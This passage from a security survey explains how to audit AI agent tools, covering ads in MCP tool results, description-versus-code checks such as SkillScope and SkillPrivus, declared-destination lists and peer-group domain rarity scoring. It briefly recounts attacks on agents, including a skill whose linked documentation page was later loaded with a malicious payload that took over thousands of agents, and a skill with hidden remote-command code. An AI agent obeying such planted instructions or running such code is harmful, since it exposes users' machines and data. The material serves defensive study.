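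### Ads for Agents

In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues applied several of these methods to advertisements in MCP tools. Their study, *Ads for Agents*, shows how much an outside observer can learn about who inserted a link and where it leads.

#### The census

The researchers looked for public traces that operators leave when they build, publish and make money from a server. They searched package registries, certificate logs, 41 directories, configuration files on GitHub, and the documentation of 173 advertising networks that target AI agents. They found 332,130 remote endpoints this way, of which 101,363 were open to anyone.

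Some advertisements may appear only in a tool's results, so the researchers also had to call tools without causing side effects. They selected tools that publishers had marked read-only, along with unmarked tools whose names contained a verb that suggested reading. They excluded tools whose names suggested private data or events that could bill an advertiser. Of 1,179,788 tools, 463,551 qualified. A language model wrote a query for each, and 214,186 tools on 79,892 servers returned a usable result. Publishers write the read-only marks themselves, so this selection reduced the risk of side effects but could not rule them out.

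Language models then classified the suspected advertisements using a common set of definitions. Of the open endpoints, 579 (0.57%) had evidence of ads: 495 had it in their metadata and 226 in their results, including 142 that had it in both. The researchers also read the packages' code without running it and found that 52 of 122,656 packages (0.04%) served ads.

These figures are lower bounds because another 159,724 endpoints required credentials and the test queries could not trigger every ad. The researchers estimate that 496 of the 87,958 servers in their sampling frame return ads, more than twice the number they confirmed.

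#### Who inserted the ads

To find out who had inserted each ad, the researchers kept the items with concrete evidence of advertising and merged those that led to the same address. This left 5,163 ads. They tested each ad against the following categories in order and assigned it to the first one that fitted:

1. **Third-party content:** the result names an outside page as its source, and the link is not on the operator's host.
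2. **Upstream API:** the server belongs to an advertising network, or the link leads to a network whose SDK is in the server's package.
3. **Operator:** the link passes through a redirect on the operator's own host. A sponsored marker or an affiliate identifier, which shows who earns a commission, also counts if the operator's own text says that it adds such content.
4. **Unknown:** the link has a marker or identifier, but nothing else shows who added it.

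| Who inserted the ad | Ads | Share of 5,163 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2,807 | 54.4% |
| Third-party content or upstream API | 205 | 4.0% |
| Unknown | 2,151 | 41.7% |

Operators may have inserted a smaller share of the ads than their lead suggests, because a redirect on the operator's own host is easy to recognise, while an ad from an upstream service may leave no trace. The researchers acknowledge that the unknown group may include ads from advertising networks.

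Their caution about affiliate identifiers is useful for other endpoints too, because an identifier in a URL can reveal one party to a transaction without showing who placed the link or who else receives data. A reviewer can follow their example by recording the type and strength of the evidence beside each owner's name.

#### Where the links begin and end

The analysis of links uses a different total, the 6,499 ads in the servers' responses. The researchers classified each link from its text alone.

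| What the link shows | Share of 6,499 |
|---|---|
| A merchant's address | 27.4% |
| A destination encoded in the link | 7.7% |
| Only a redirect on the operator's own host | 41.0% |
| Only an address at an affiliate network | 23.9% |

The links in the last two groups hide their destination and make up 64.9% of the total. In total, 46.1% of all links began on the operator's registrable domain, so they count as first-party under the domain rule. Most of these were redirects to a destination the link did not show. A first-party label therefore identifies who receives the first request, but not where the user or the data ends up.

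A first-party label doesn't rule out advertising either. The server at `mcp.feedico.io` returned 80 links to `partner.feedico.io`. The rule correctly classifies them as first-party, but Feedico is an advertising network.

The EasyList blocklist matched only 292 of the links (4.5%), and EasyPrivacy, its companion list for tracking, matched only 845 (13.0%). Tracker ownership databases connected more of the links, 1,817 (28.0%), with known organisations. Many of the unmatched links began on the operator's host, and others went straight to a merchant, carrying an affiliate identifier. A list of hosts could block those links only by also blocking the operator's or merchant's ordinary pages.

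All these percentages describe advertising links from 226 servers. They don't measure how often ordinary tools' API requests go through redirects, or how many of those requests a blocklist would match.

### Reading a link without opening it

Opening an advertising link contacts every host on the route and can register a click, which may cost the advertiser money. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore opened none of the links and instead decoded any destination contained in the links' text.

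In this invented link, the destination is in a parameter called `url`:

`https://go.example.net/click?id=77&url=https%3A%2F%2Fhotel.example.org%2Frooms`

In percent-encoding, `%3A` stands for a colon and `%2F` for a slash, so the parameter contains `https://hotel.example.org/rooms`. Other common names for such parameters include `dest`, `target` and `redirect`. A link can also carry its destination in base64, often as part of the path:

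`https://go.example.net/r/aHR0cHM6Ly9ob3RlbC5leGFtcGxlLm9yZw`

The last part decodes to `https://hotel.example.org`. A decoded address may be another redirect that contains an address, so the program repeats the process until it finds no more.

The result is the link's declared destination. The server at `go.example.net` could ignore it, add another redirect or treat some visitors differently. A reviewer should record both hosts, because the redirecting server receives the request and the click's identifier wherever the visitor goes next.

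Decoding a link such as `https://example.com/go/abc123` does not reveal the final host, the number of companies along the way or the information each one receives, because `abc123` is only a reference to a destination stored on the operator's server. The operator can also change the destination without changing the link. The intermediate stops can matter for privacy. Roux and colleagues (2026), whom Pouryousef and colleagues cite, studied websites that share shopping deals and found that 67.9% of affiliate redirect chains added further tracking techniques.

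Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results include a separate annotation for each ad, giving the advertiser and the link's destination. Host applications could then show this information to the user regardless of what the model wrote. However, the operator would supply the annotation, so if the link were an opaque redirect, the host application could not check the stated destination without opening the link.

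## Comparing a tool's description with where its code sends data

Knowing who owns an endpoint does not settle whether a tool has a reason to contact it. The main public statement of a tool's purpose is its description, so a reviewer can check whether the description accounts for what the code does. This consistency check has three steps:

1. List the actions, kinds of data and outside services that the description mentions or clearly implies. Together they form the declared scope.
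2. Work out from the code what the tool does with data, including where each piece comes from and where it goes.
3. Flag every flow that the declared scope does not cover.

Suppose the invented weather tool's description is "Gets the forecast for a city from our weather service". This covers the request to `api.example.co.uk` but not the one that sends the city to `stats.example.net`. Whether it covers the request to `maps.example.org` is a matter of judgement, because a forecast service may need to look up where a city is.

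Most of the detailed results are for agent skills, whose description and code come in one folder. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) applies the same comparison to public repositories of MCP servers. It does not attribute malice to individual maintainers, because a mismatch may only mean the documentation is outdated or incomplete.

### Undeclared flows and less detailed descriptions

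No description covers everything a program does, so a checker that flagged every difference would flag nearly every tool. He et al. therefore distinguish descriptions that are inconsistent with the code from those that are just less detailed.

In one example, a tool's description is "Read target files and run a fixed analysis workflow", but its code reads an API key and sends it to an outside endpoint. Reading the key is an undeclared behaviour, a security-relevant operation that the description does not cover. Sending it out is an undeclared flow, a path between such operations that the description does not cover.

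Another skill's description says that it reads local files and produces a summary report, and its code saves that report as `output/report.json`. The description omits the file's location, but saving a report is part of producing one. He et al. call this a "coarser description" and do not count it as an inconsistency.

The same distinction applies to endpoints. If a description mentions an online weather service without naming it, the hostname is a missing detail. If the description states that all calculations happen on the user's machine, any request to a weather service is undeclared.

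### SkillScope step by step

He and colleagues built a program called SkillScope to make this distinction automatically. A separate paper, *SkillScope* (2026), instead addresses skills that have more privileges than the user's current task requires.

He and colleagues first built a taxonomy of security-relevant behaviour. Two of them read the SKILL.md files of 920 skills, without looking at the code, and recorded what each file explicitly declared. The resulting taxonomy has 11 categories, including file reads, command execution, network access and access to secrets, and 32 narrower labels. On a pilot set of 120 skills, the two readers chose identical categories for 90% of the skills and identical narrower labels for 78%, which suggests that even careful readers disagree fairly often about what a description declares.

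SkillScope then builds a graph of the security-relevant operations in the code. It uses Joern, a program that maps how the parts of a codebase depend on one another, and applies keyword rules to find these operations. For example, `os.getenv(` suggests access to a secret, and `requests.post(` suggests a network request. Each match becomes a node, and the graph leaves out the rest of the program. Each node keeps the original code, such as `os.getenv('API_KEY')`, because a category like "file read" doesn't distinguish reading a private key from reading an ordinary data file.

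SkillScope starts from one node, follows the flow of data and the order of execution through the program, and adds a link if it reaches another node. An API key might pass through several variables before `requests.post` sends it, but the graph shows a single link from the key to the request. SkillScope also links operations in different files when one file imports or calls the other. For a PDF-processing skill with eight code files, the graph had 250 nodes and 301 links.

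GPT-5 makes the final judgement. It receives the whole SKILL.md file, the graph and the taxonomy, and extracts what the description declares. It then checks the graph's nodes for undeclared credentials, outside parties, permissions or storage locations, and its links for undeclared paths across a security boundary, such as from a local secret to an outside endpoint. One such node or link makes the skill inconsistent. If every missing detail falls within a declared capability, the model instead classifies the description as coarser than the code. It can also classify the evidence as insufficient.

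#### Accuracy

He et al. tested SkillScope on 4,556 skills they collected in March 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community catalogues. Two of the researchers also reviewed every skill by hand, without seeing SkillScope's results or each other's.

SkillScope flagged 487 skills, and the reviewers confirmed 413 of them, a precision of 84.8%. It missed 15 inconsistent skills, for a recall of 96.5%. In total, 428 skills (9.4%) were inconsistent, and another 1,106 (24.3%) had coarser descriptions.

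The recall figure may be too high. Each reviewer reviewed all 4,556 skills in about nine working days, or roughly one skill a minute. At that speed, a reviewer could easily overlook a well-hidden flow that SkillScope had also missed.

In most of the 74 false alarms, SkillScope treated behavior as undeclared when the description had only covered it in less detail. In 35, it flagged local details, such as a file path, that a declared capability already covered. In another 23, the description covered the outside service or the use of a secret but not the exact flow.

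To measure what each component contributed, He and colleagues repeated the test on 300 skills, 38 of them inconsistent, with parts of the system removed:

| What GPT-5 received with the description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and taxonomy | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Graph only | 72.3% | 89.5% |
| Source code and taxonomy | 90.9% | 79.0% |
| Source code only | 66.0% | 81.6% |

Without the taxonomy, the model more often misclassified a missing detail as an inconsistency. When it read the source code instead of the graph, it missed eight inconsistent skills rather than two, mostly because it failed to trace data flows between operations. The sample is small, so a few skills account for these differences.

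#### What the flagged skills were doing

| Undeclared behaviour or flow | Skills | Share of 413 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a credential and forwarding it to an external service | 212 | 51.3% |
| Passing user input or local content to a command | 91 | 22.0% |
| Running local code, changing permissions or adding dependencies | 54 | 13.1% |
| Storing data or changing settings locally | 21 | 5.1% |
| Connecting to another platform or changing where data goes | 19 | 4.6% |
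| Directly exceeding the described security boundary | 16 | 3.9% |

In some of the 212 credential cases, the tool was described as doing a local task, such as analysing code style, but its code contacted an outside service. In others, the description mentioned the service but not the key that the code sent to it. Sending a key to the service that issued it is normal, because most commercial APIs require one to identify the customer, so the 212 cases are not a count of thefts. He and colleagues do not report how many cases were of each type, and they did not try to judge intent.

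All but one of SkillScope's misses came from SDK clients and other indirect calls that its keyword rules don't match. For example, `client.chat.completions.create(...)` sends an API key to a model provider, but nothing in the call looks like a network request.

Even when SkillScope finds a request, it may not identify the recipient. A node containing `requests.post(endpoint, ...)` shows that data leaves the machine, but the value of `endpoint` may be in another file or in the user's settings. The reviewer still has to identify the host and who controls it to tell whether, for example, a key is going to its own provider or to a stranger.

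### Comparing sets of capabilities

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, turn the check into a comparison of two sets. They use a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as making web requests, reading sensitive files and transmitting credentials. For a skill *s*, D(*s*) is the set of capabilities that its metadata declares, and A(*s*) is the set that its code and instructions use. The comparison gives two kinds of deviation:

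- A(*s*) \ D(*s*) contains the capabilities that the skill uses but does not declare.
- D(*s*) \ A(*s*) contains the capabilities that it declares but does not use.

If a skill is described as reading and writing files, but its code reads files and makes web requests, then the web requests are undeclared and the declared ability to write files is unused.

Ordinary parsers extract capabilities from structured fields and code, while a language model extracts them from the prose. The model must quote a passage to support each capability it reports, and a filter rejects any quotation that does not appear in the skill.

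Wu, Li and Liu applied the method to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found at least one deviation in 80.0% of them. This is far higher than SkillScope's 9.4%, largely because the two methods count different text as the description. SkillScope uses the whole SKILL.md file, whereas Wu, Li and Liu use only the metadata and treat the instructions as behaviour. They therefore count a deviation even when a skill's instructions openly explain a web request that its metadata leaves out. The 80.0% also includes skills whose only deviation is an unused capability.

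The researchers attribute 81.1% of the 163,754 deviations they classified to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The adversarial share is probably too high. One classification rule labels a deviation as credential theft when a skill both accesses credentials and produces outbound network traffic. But the analysis records only the kind of operation at each end of a flow, not the destination, so it can't distinguish a call to the skill's own service from a call to any other host, as Wu, Li and Liu acknowledge.

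Two people checked 150 of the deviations. When both could reach an answer, the recorded evidence supported the claimed capability between 88% and 98% of the time. They did not check the intent labels.

The same evidence can help find malware. A detector built on it reached an F1 of 0.949 across 906 skills, but 360 of the 404 malicious skills were synthetic attacks that the researchers had generated with published methods. On the benchmark's real-world portion, F1 fell to 0.68, and the detector found 28 of the 44 malicious skills. The same language model found 14 in a single audit without the structured evidence.

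One of the real samples was a presentation-editing skill that declared only file access. A line in a long JavaScript file decoded a hidden command that connected to a fixed IP address every 30 seconds and let whoever controlled that address run commands on the user's machine. The language model classified the skill as safe even when given the evidence. A fixed rule overrode that classification because the code decoded hidden text and ran it, and the skill had declared neither action.

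### Judging whether a flow suits the data

A flow can match a tool's description and still mishandle someone's data. Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPrivus*, therefore ask whether each flow suits both the skill's stated purpose and the kind of data involved. They adapt contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows follow the norms of their setting. For example, a patient may share symptoms with a doctor, but the doctor should not pass them on to the patient's employer.

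SkillPrivus breaks a skill's code and instructions into "data moves", in which the skill reads, infers, saves, sends or deletes information. For each move, a language model records whose data it is, what kind of data it is, which component sends it, who receives it and on what conditions. The model then writes down what both the skill's purpose and the norms for that kind of data would allow, and flags any move that goes further.

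One skill was advertised as a way to "talk to your Apple Health data". SkillPrivus did not flag the skill for reading health records on the user's machine. But the skill also sent users' health questions and an API key to `api.transition.fun`, a service its description did not name. SkillPrivus records the recipient each time data moves, so the reviewer had a host to investigate. The reviewer would still need to find out whether the skill's publisher runs that service.

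In completed audits of 563 skills that handle personal data, SkillPrivus flagged 2,144 of 22,158 data moves (9.7%), and 307 of the skills (54.5%) had at least one flagged move. The recipient was the main problem in 33.7% of the flagged moves, while 54.2% involved a kind of data that the purpose did not cover. Some recipients were local. For example, a skill for searching Chrome history left a copy of the user's browsing history in a temporary folder that other programs could read.

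These judgements are less certain than the percentages suggest. Three doctoral students assessed 311 moves from 21 skills, and SkillPrivus's judgements matched theirs 83.2% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. But most moves were appropriate, so a checker that approved everything would also have matched the students often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.346 between SkillPrivus and the students, compared with 0.478 among the students.

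The choice of model also affects the results. On 37 skills that NVIDIA had already screened for security problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b flagged 7.26% of moves and GPT-5 flagged 2.66%. The 54.5% figure comes from gpt-oss-120b, so a stricter or more lenient model could change it considerably.

### Comparing capabilities with declared tools

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured what a skill can do once installed, whether or not anyone intends harm. In July and August 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings from the SkillsMP and ClawHub marketplaces. A language model read every file in each skill and listed the skill's capabilities. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and in most cases a separate model assessed the record of the run.

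The files showed evidence of network access in 31% of listings and of credential access in 13%. The 397 listings with both had a possible route for sending credentials out. Only 338 listings (5.4%) were judged malicious or suspicious, so a marketplace that screens only for malice would accept many skills with such a route.

The study also compared these capabilities with `allowed-tools`, an optional field in which an author lists the tools a skill may use without asking. Of the 6,061 listings with readable metadata, 770 (12.7%) listed any tools. Among those:

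- 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do.
- 304 (39%) overstated it.
- 166 (22%) matched it.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because 157 listings understated one capability and overstated another. Listings most often left out network access and the ability to run shell commands. The field has no way to declare access to credentials, so the comparison excluded that capability.

Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% received the same verdict. The declaration figures also depend on capabilities that a language model inferred, so some apparent understatements may be scanning errors.

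The four methods answer different questions, and their headline figures are not competing estimates of one problem:

| Method | What it treats as declared | What it compares with that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScope | The whole SKILL.md file | Operations and paths in the code | 9.4% of 4,556 skills were inconsistent |
| Behavioral Integrity Verification | The metadata | Capabilities in the code and instructions | 80.0% of 49,943 skills had a deviation |
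| SkillPrivus | The stated purpose, limited by norms for the data | Each use of personal data | 54.5% of 563 skills had a flagged move |
| Attack-surface profiling | The list of pre-approved tools | Capabilities inferred from all the files | 59% of 770 listings that declared tools understated their capabilities |

SkillScope and SkillPrivus are more useful than a list of capabilities to a reviewer looking for unexpected endpoints, because they show which data leaves. A capability comparison would probably have missed the blind copies in postmark-mcp, since an email tool declares and uses the ability to send email.

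### When the description is a poor standard

All of these checks rely at least partly on text that the tool's author wrote. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the skill format ties the description to the instructions that follow it. It also argues that a description is too imprecise to establish whether a skill stays within its purpose.

A tool's author can evade this comparison by writing a vague description. For example, "Uses online services to help with your everyday tasks" covers almost any request to any host. SkillScope might accept such a request as a missing detail, and a comparison of capabilities would find network access in both the description and the code. A checker can therefore be more likely to flag a tool with a careful description, because more of its behaviour falls outside what the description covers. Marketplaces could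 counter this by rejecting descriptions that do not specify which kinds of data leave the machine and who receives them.

An author can also disclose a harmful flow. If the weather tool's description disclosed that it sends the user's whole conversation to an advertising company, the code would match the description and the tool would pass the consistency check, although few people would expect a forecast to require their conversation. Comparing GPT Actions with their privacy policies has the same limit, since a policy can accurately disclose excessive collection.

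SkillPrivus tries to prevent this with a rule that overrides the description. Health data, other legally sensitive data, credentials and anything another person has confided must stay on the user's machine unless the skill explicitly asks for consent. The rule catches some harmful flows disclosed in the description, but also some necessary ones. SkillPrivus flagged a Zoom skill for sending login credentials to Zoom's own servers, although a skill for managing Zoom meetings can hardly work without doing so.

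A skill's behaviour can change without any change to its files. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which the security company Air Security published a skill that directed agents to a documentation page the company controlled. After the skill passed review, the company added a malicious payload to the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. None of the scanners applied to the skill had found anything. A consistency check could not have found the harmful behaviour either, because it was not in the files at the time of the review, but the check could have recorded the documentation host as an outside source of instructions.

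### What a list of destinations would change

A tool could come with a list of its destinations in a form that software can read. For the weather tool, the list might look like this:

```yaml
destinations:
  - host: api.example.co.uk
    data: city
    purpose: forecast
  - host: maps.example.org
    data: city
    purpose: find coordinates
  - host: in.crashlog.example
    data: error details
    purpose: crash reports
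```

A program could subtract these hosts from the four that the reviewer extracted from the code, which would leave `stats.example.net` as the undeclared host without needing a language model to interpret a sentence. The `data` field allows a second check. The code sends the city to the crash-reporting service, but the list permits only error details.

*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a more general manifest for agent skills. Each entry specifies a capability and whether to permit it, and can add constraints. One group of capabilities covers network activity, including fetching web pages, submitting data and calling outside APIs. A constraint could limit such a capability to particular hosts. MCP Apps, an extension for interactive interfaces, already lets a server declare the domains its interface needs.

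Li, Wu and colleagues expect declared endpoints to make two other defences practical: blocking connections to unlisted hosts, and noticing transfers that do not fit the skill's purpose. Declaring endpoints would mean extra work for skill authors, who would have to list connections they can now leave unstated.

A list would help much less if applications could ignore it. The `allowed-tools` field already has this problem. Claude Code uses it when deciding whether a tool may run, but Anthropic's Agent SDK does not read it. A user could install a skill because its declaration looks narrow, then run it in an application where the declaration has no effect.

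Authors could also make the list too broad. An entry that permits every host is as uninformative as a vague description, although a program can detect it immediately. Some tools, such as web-page readers, would legitimately need one. A list that includes a hotel tool's reservations API also doesn't show which companies that API forwards the booking to.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or independent assessor, rather than the tool's author, could write the profile. The assessor would derive the capabilities from the files, attach the evidence and sign the profile for one exact version. The author would no longer control the standard of comparison, but the profile would still miss anything the assessor failed to extract. The researchers have not built or tested such a system.

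Enforcement would probably change the mistakes that authors make. Pandey and colleagues note that developers of Android apps and browser extensions, whose platforms enforce permissions, tended to request more than they needed. Skill authors tend to declare less than their skills use, and the `allowed-tools` field does not stop a skill from using tools it omits. If an application blocked every unlisted host, an author who forgot one would soon hear from users that the tool had stopped working. Authors might then list extra hosts to be safe, so reviewers would also have to look for listed hosts that the code never contacts.

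## Finding outliers among similar tools

Peer comparison checks a tool's behavior against that of similar tools made by other people. The tool's author writes its description but has much less control over what those other tools do. If most weather tools contact a forecast provider, and one also contacts a host that no other weather tool uses, a reviewer has reason to examine that host even if the description mentions it.

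The comparison uses the records the reviewer has already extracted, with each host reduced to its registrable domain:

1. Group the tools by function.
2. Merge copies, so that each independent publisher in the group counts once.
3. For each domain that a tool's code contacts, count how many other publishers in the group reference it.
4. Rank the tool's domains from rarest to most common, and investigate the rarest first.

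The ranking helps a reviewer decide where to spend time, but it takes other evidence to show whether a rare domain is harmful.

### Peer comparison in Android research

The method comes from research on phone apps. Android used to show users the permissions an app requested before they installed it, but nearly every app triggered warnings, so people ignored them. *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps* (Peng, Gates and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier finding that 93% of free apps requested at least one permission that Android classed as dangerous. The paper proposes showing users how risky an app's requests are compared with those of other apps.

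The simplest model sets the probability of each permission to the share of apps that request it. It then multiplies the probabilities of everything an app requests and everything it leaves out, and gives less probable combinations higher risk scores. A refined version lowers the assumed probability of critical permissions, so a rare and dangerous request raises the score more than a rare but harmless one.

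#### CHABADA

Comparing an app with the whole market can mislead, because a navigation app needs the user's location and a wallpaper app doesn't. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) compared apps with others that had similar descriptions. The paper's program, CHABADA, started from 22,521 free apps in Google's store. A statistical model identified 30 topics from words that often occur together in the descriptions, and CHABADA grouped apps with similar mixes of topics into 32 clusters.

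CHABADA then listed the sensitive functions that each app's code called, such as those that read the location or send text messages. For each cluster, it trained a one-class classifier, which learns the usual pattern from ordinary examples and needs no examples of malware. It ranked apps higher the further they were from that pattern.

For example, the description of an app called London Restaurants Bars & Pubs + placed it among 1,273 navigation and travel apps, where reading the location is normal. But the app also read the phone number, the device's identifier and the list of user accounts, which is unusual in that cluster. It sent this information to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

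One of the researchers reviewed the five highest-ranked apps in each cluster, 160 in total. Of these, 42 (26%) were malicious and 98 (61%) were benign. The other 20 (13%) did something undisclosed that was not necessarily against the user's interests.

Gorla and colleagues also tested CHABADA on 172 known malicious apps. They had trained the classifiers only on apps they believed to be benign, so every attack was new to the program. They repeated the test with the store's own categories and with no groups:

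| How the apps were grouped | Malicious apps flagged | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| By topics in their descriptions | 56% | 16% |
| By store category | 47% | 16% |
| Not grouped | 24% | 15% |

Grouping apps by topic more than doubled the share of malware caught, with almost no change in false alarms. *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors* (Gorla, 2015) reports a later detection rate of over 70% for new malware.

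Some of CHABADA's false alarms would probably recur with AI tools. It placed a keyboard app among language-learning apps because more than half of the app's description was about the languages it supported. It also flagged two poker games because they did not collect personal data, whereas many apps in their cluster contained advertising libraries that did.

#### MUDFLOW

CHABADA recorded that an app read the phone number, but not where the number went. *Mining Apps for Abnormal Usage of Sensitive Data* (Avdiienko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2015) describes a later program, MUDFLOW, which compared apps by their data flows, tracing sensitive data from the function that reads it to the function that stores or sends it. The Twitter app, for example, used account information to manage synchronisation between devices. The malicious app danti604 read identifiers for the phone and its subscriber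 and sent them to a web server.

MUDFLOW groups apps by the kinds of data they read instead of by their descriptions. Within each group, it measures how far an app's flows are from those of the five most similar benign apps. A one-class classifier then combines these distances and labels the app as likely benign or likely malicious.

Using 2,866 popular apps as its baseline, MUDFLOW detected 86.4% of 15,338 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 18.7% of benign ones. It also detected 93 of 96 repackaged apps, which are copies of genuine apps with harmful additions. Repackaged apps are the closest parallel to postmark-mcp, a copy of a genuine server with one added data flow.

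Tracing the flows took two months on a server with 64 processor cores and 730 GB of memory, and a single app sometimes took more than 24 hours. When Avdiienko and colleagues recorded only which data an app read, they still caught 81.7% of the malware, with 17.5% false alarms. They consider this simpler method easy to fool, because an attacker can modify an app that already reads the data so that it sends the data elsewhere.

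Gorla's team classed many apps as malicious because their advertising libraries collected personal data, whereas MUDFLOW ignores flows inside 12 named advertising libraries. Those flows are so common that including them would make other leaks look normal, but being common doesn't determine whether users should accept them.

#### From permissions to domains

Neither program compared the recipients of data. MUDFLOW recorded the function that opened a connection, such as `URL.openConnection()`, but not the address it connected to. Gorla and her colleagues hoped to run the apps in later work to get details of the remote resources.

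For each privilege an app uses, *Apples and Oranges* (Ion and Jana, 2015) calculates the share of the app's peer group that also uses it, then turns these shares into an "unexpectedness" value for the app. The paper applied this method to 44,000 Chrome extensions and more than a million Android apps. This way of counting would transfer easily to domains.

By 2017, Google was using peer groups in its app store. *Identifying Intrusive Mobile Apps Using Peer Group Analysis* (Pelikan, Hogben and Erlingsson, 2017) gives the example of colouring-book apps, most of which do not need the user's precise location. Google looks for anomalies in the permissions an app requests and in its observed behaviour, and uses the results to decide which apps its experts should examine more closely. The company's post does not report how accurate the method is.

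No published study appears to have measured how well rare domains identify harmful MCP servers, GPT Actions or skills. Recent work on anomalies in AI agents mostly examines what an agent does during a task. For example, *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for unusual agent behaviour, which may be triggered by the user's prompt or a tool's response. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites several similar systems, including TrajAD and SentinelAgent. The Android results are therefore the closest evidence for comparing tools with their peers, but they concern functions and data flows rather than domains.

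### A rarity score

A simple score for a domain is its surprise, measured in bits:

surprise = −log₂((n + 1) / (M + 2))

Here *M* is the number of other tools in the peer group, and *n* is how many of them reference the domain. The fraction estimates the probability that another tool of the same kind would reference it. The added 1 and 2 prevent a domain that no other tool uses from having a probability of zero and an infinite score. Each extra bit in the score means the estimated probability is half as large.

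Suppose the invented weather tool has 40 peers, each from a different publisher. Its four domains might score as follows:

| Domain | What it does | *n* | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `example.org` | Provides a map API | 30 | 0.44 bits |
| `crashlog.example` | Receives crash reports | 12 | 1.69 bits |
| `example.co.uk` | Provides the publisher's own forecasts | 0 | 5.39 bits |
| `example.net` | Unknown | 0 | 5.39 bits |

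For the map provider, the fraction is 31/42, or about 0.74, which gives 0.44 bits. For the unknown domain, it is 1/42, which gives 5.39 bits.

The publisher's own domain has the same score as the unknown one, although it is harmless. This will happen often, because competitors rarely call each other's servers. Rarity therefore has to be combined with other evidence:

| Evidence | `example.co.uk` | `example.net` |
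|---|---|---|
| Owner | The publisher | Hidden in the registration record |
| Domain registered | 12 years ago | Three weeks before the release |
| Data sent | City | City |
| First version to use it | 1.0.0 | 1.4.0 |

Each fact about `example.net` could have an innocent explanation. Small companies hide their registration details, and a new analytics service needs a new domain. Together, though, the facts give a reviewer good reason to ask the publisher what the domain is for.

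Domain age is less useful on shared hosting. An attacker can create a new address under `workers.dev` in minutes, but a registration record would show only the age of Cloudflare's domain. An old domain may also have been sold recently.

The data sent does not distinguish these two domains, but it can make the crash-reporting service stand out. Twelve of the 40 peers use that service, so its domain looks fairly ordinary. Suppose only one of those 12 also sends it the user's city. If the reviewer counts pairs of domain and data type, as MUDFLOW counted pairs of source and destination functions, *n* falls to 1 and the score rises to 4.39 bits, which flags a familiar recipient that is getting unusual data.

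Scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable because the highest possible score rises with the number of peers, from 2.32 bits with three to 8.65 bits with 400. A fixed threshold of 5 bits could never flag a tool with fewer than 30 peers, so it is better to rank domains within a group and report *n* and *M* beside each score.

A reviewer could add up the scores of all a tool's domains, but the total would mostly reflect how many services the tool uses. However, a developer could always lower the total by removing something, which is a property Peng and colleagues wanted in a risk score. Common domains that a tool does not contact also add nothing to it, so this method would avoid CHABADA's mistake with the poker games.

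For webhooks at a popular service such as Discord, the reviewer has to count identifiers instead of domains, because the service's domain will have a low score.

### Choosing the peer group

The same domain can look common or rare depending on the group. If the reviewer put the weather tools into a group of 4,000 data services, and the same 30 tools were the only ones to use the map provider, the provider's score would rise from 0.44 to 7.01 bits, making an ordinary provider look highly suspicious. In a very narrow group, chance has more influence because one or two tools can change the result.

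Pelikan and colleagues found that fixed app store categories were too coarse and took a lot of work to maintain by hand. Google instead trained a model that represents each app as a list of numbers, based on its description and data such as installs. Apps with similar numbers form a group. A reviewer of AI tools could group them the same way, using their descriptions and argument names.

Fixed categories would be even less useful for MCP servers, because most tools would fall into one of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which 67% were for software development. That category would need to be divided, because a tool that searches code needs different services from one that deploys it to a server.

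Grouping individual tools instead of whole servers can also help. Zha and colleagues found 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers, or about nine per server. A server that offers both weather forecasts and calendar functions fits poorly into either group, but each of its tools may have close peers. To compare individual tools, the reviewer needs to know which function in the code uses each domain.

A tool's author can influence which group it is compared with by changing its description. London Restaurants would have looked normal if its description had mentioned its advertising, because CHABADA would have placed it among other advertising apps. An attacker could describe a malicious weather tool as a marketing assistant for the same reason, although fewer people looking for a forecast would install it. The reviewer can also compare the tool with a second group, chosen by what the code does, and look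 for an explanation of any domain that is common in one group and rare in the other.

Grouping by behaviour does not always work either. MUDFLOW measured how well each data type separated malicious from benign apps, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most types scored above 0.9, but account information scored only 0.53, even though 320 benign apps read it.

#### Tools with no natural peers

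A web browser or a program that fetches any URL has no typical set of destinations. If a reviewer compared such tools by every host they have contacted, the differences would mostly reflect their users' interests. The reviewer should score only the hosts fixed in the code, not those the caller chooses. For a web-page reader, a fixed analytics host may be the only domain left to compare.

General-purpose tools cause false alarms in other kinds of scanner too. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) scanned 33 local servers and judged only six of 27 pattern-matching alerts to be genuine. Nine of the 27 came from a single browser-control server and flagged things it is meant to do, such as taking screenshots and running JavaScript.

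A server for one company's product may have no peers except unofficial servers for the same product, but these are still useful for comparison. If five independent servers for an error-monitoring service contact only that service, a sixth that also contacts a file-sharing site stands out. With so few peers, though, the file-sharing site scores only 2.81 bits, so the reviewer has to rely more on ownership and the tool's own history.

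#### Counting clones once

Copies of a tool can make a rare domain look common. Suppose an attacker publishes 30 more copies of the malicious weather tool under different names. If each copy counted, the unknown domain would have *n* = 30 in a group of 70, and its score would fall from 5.39 to 1.22 bits.

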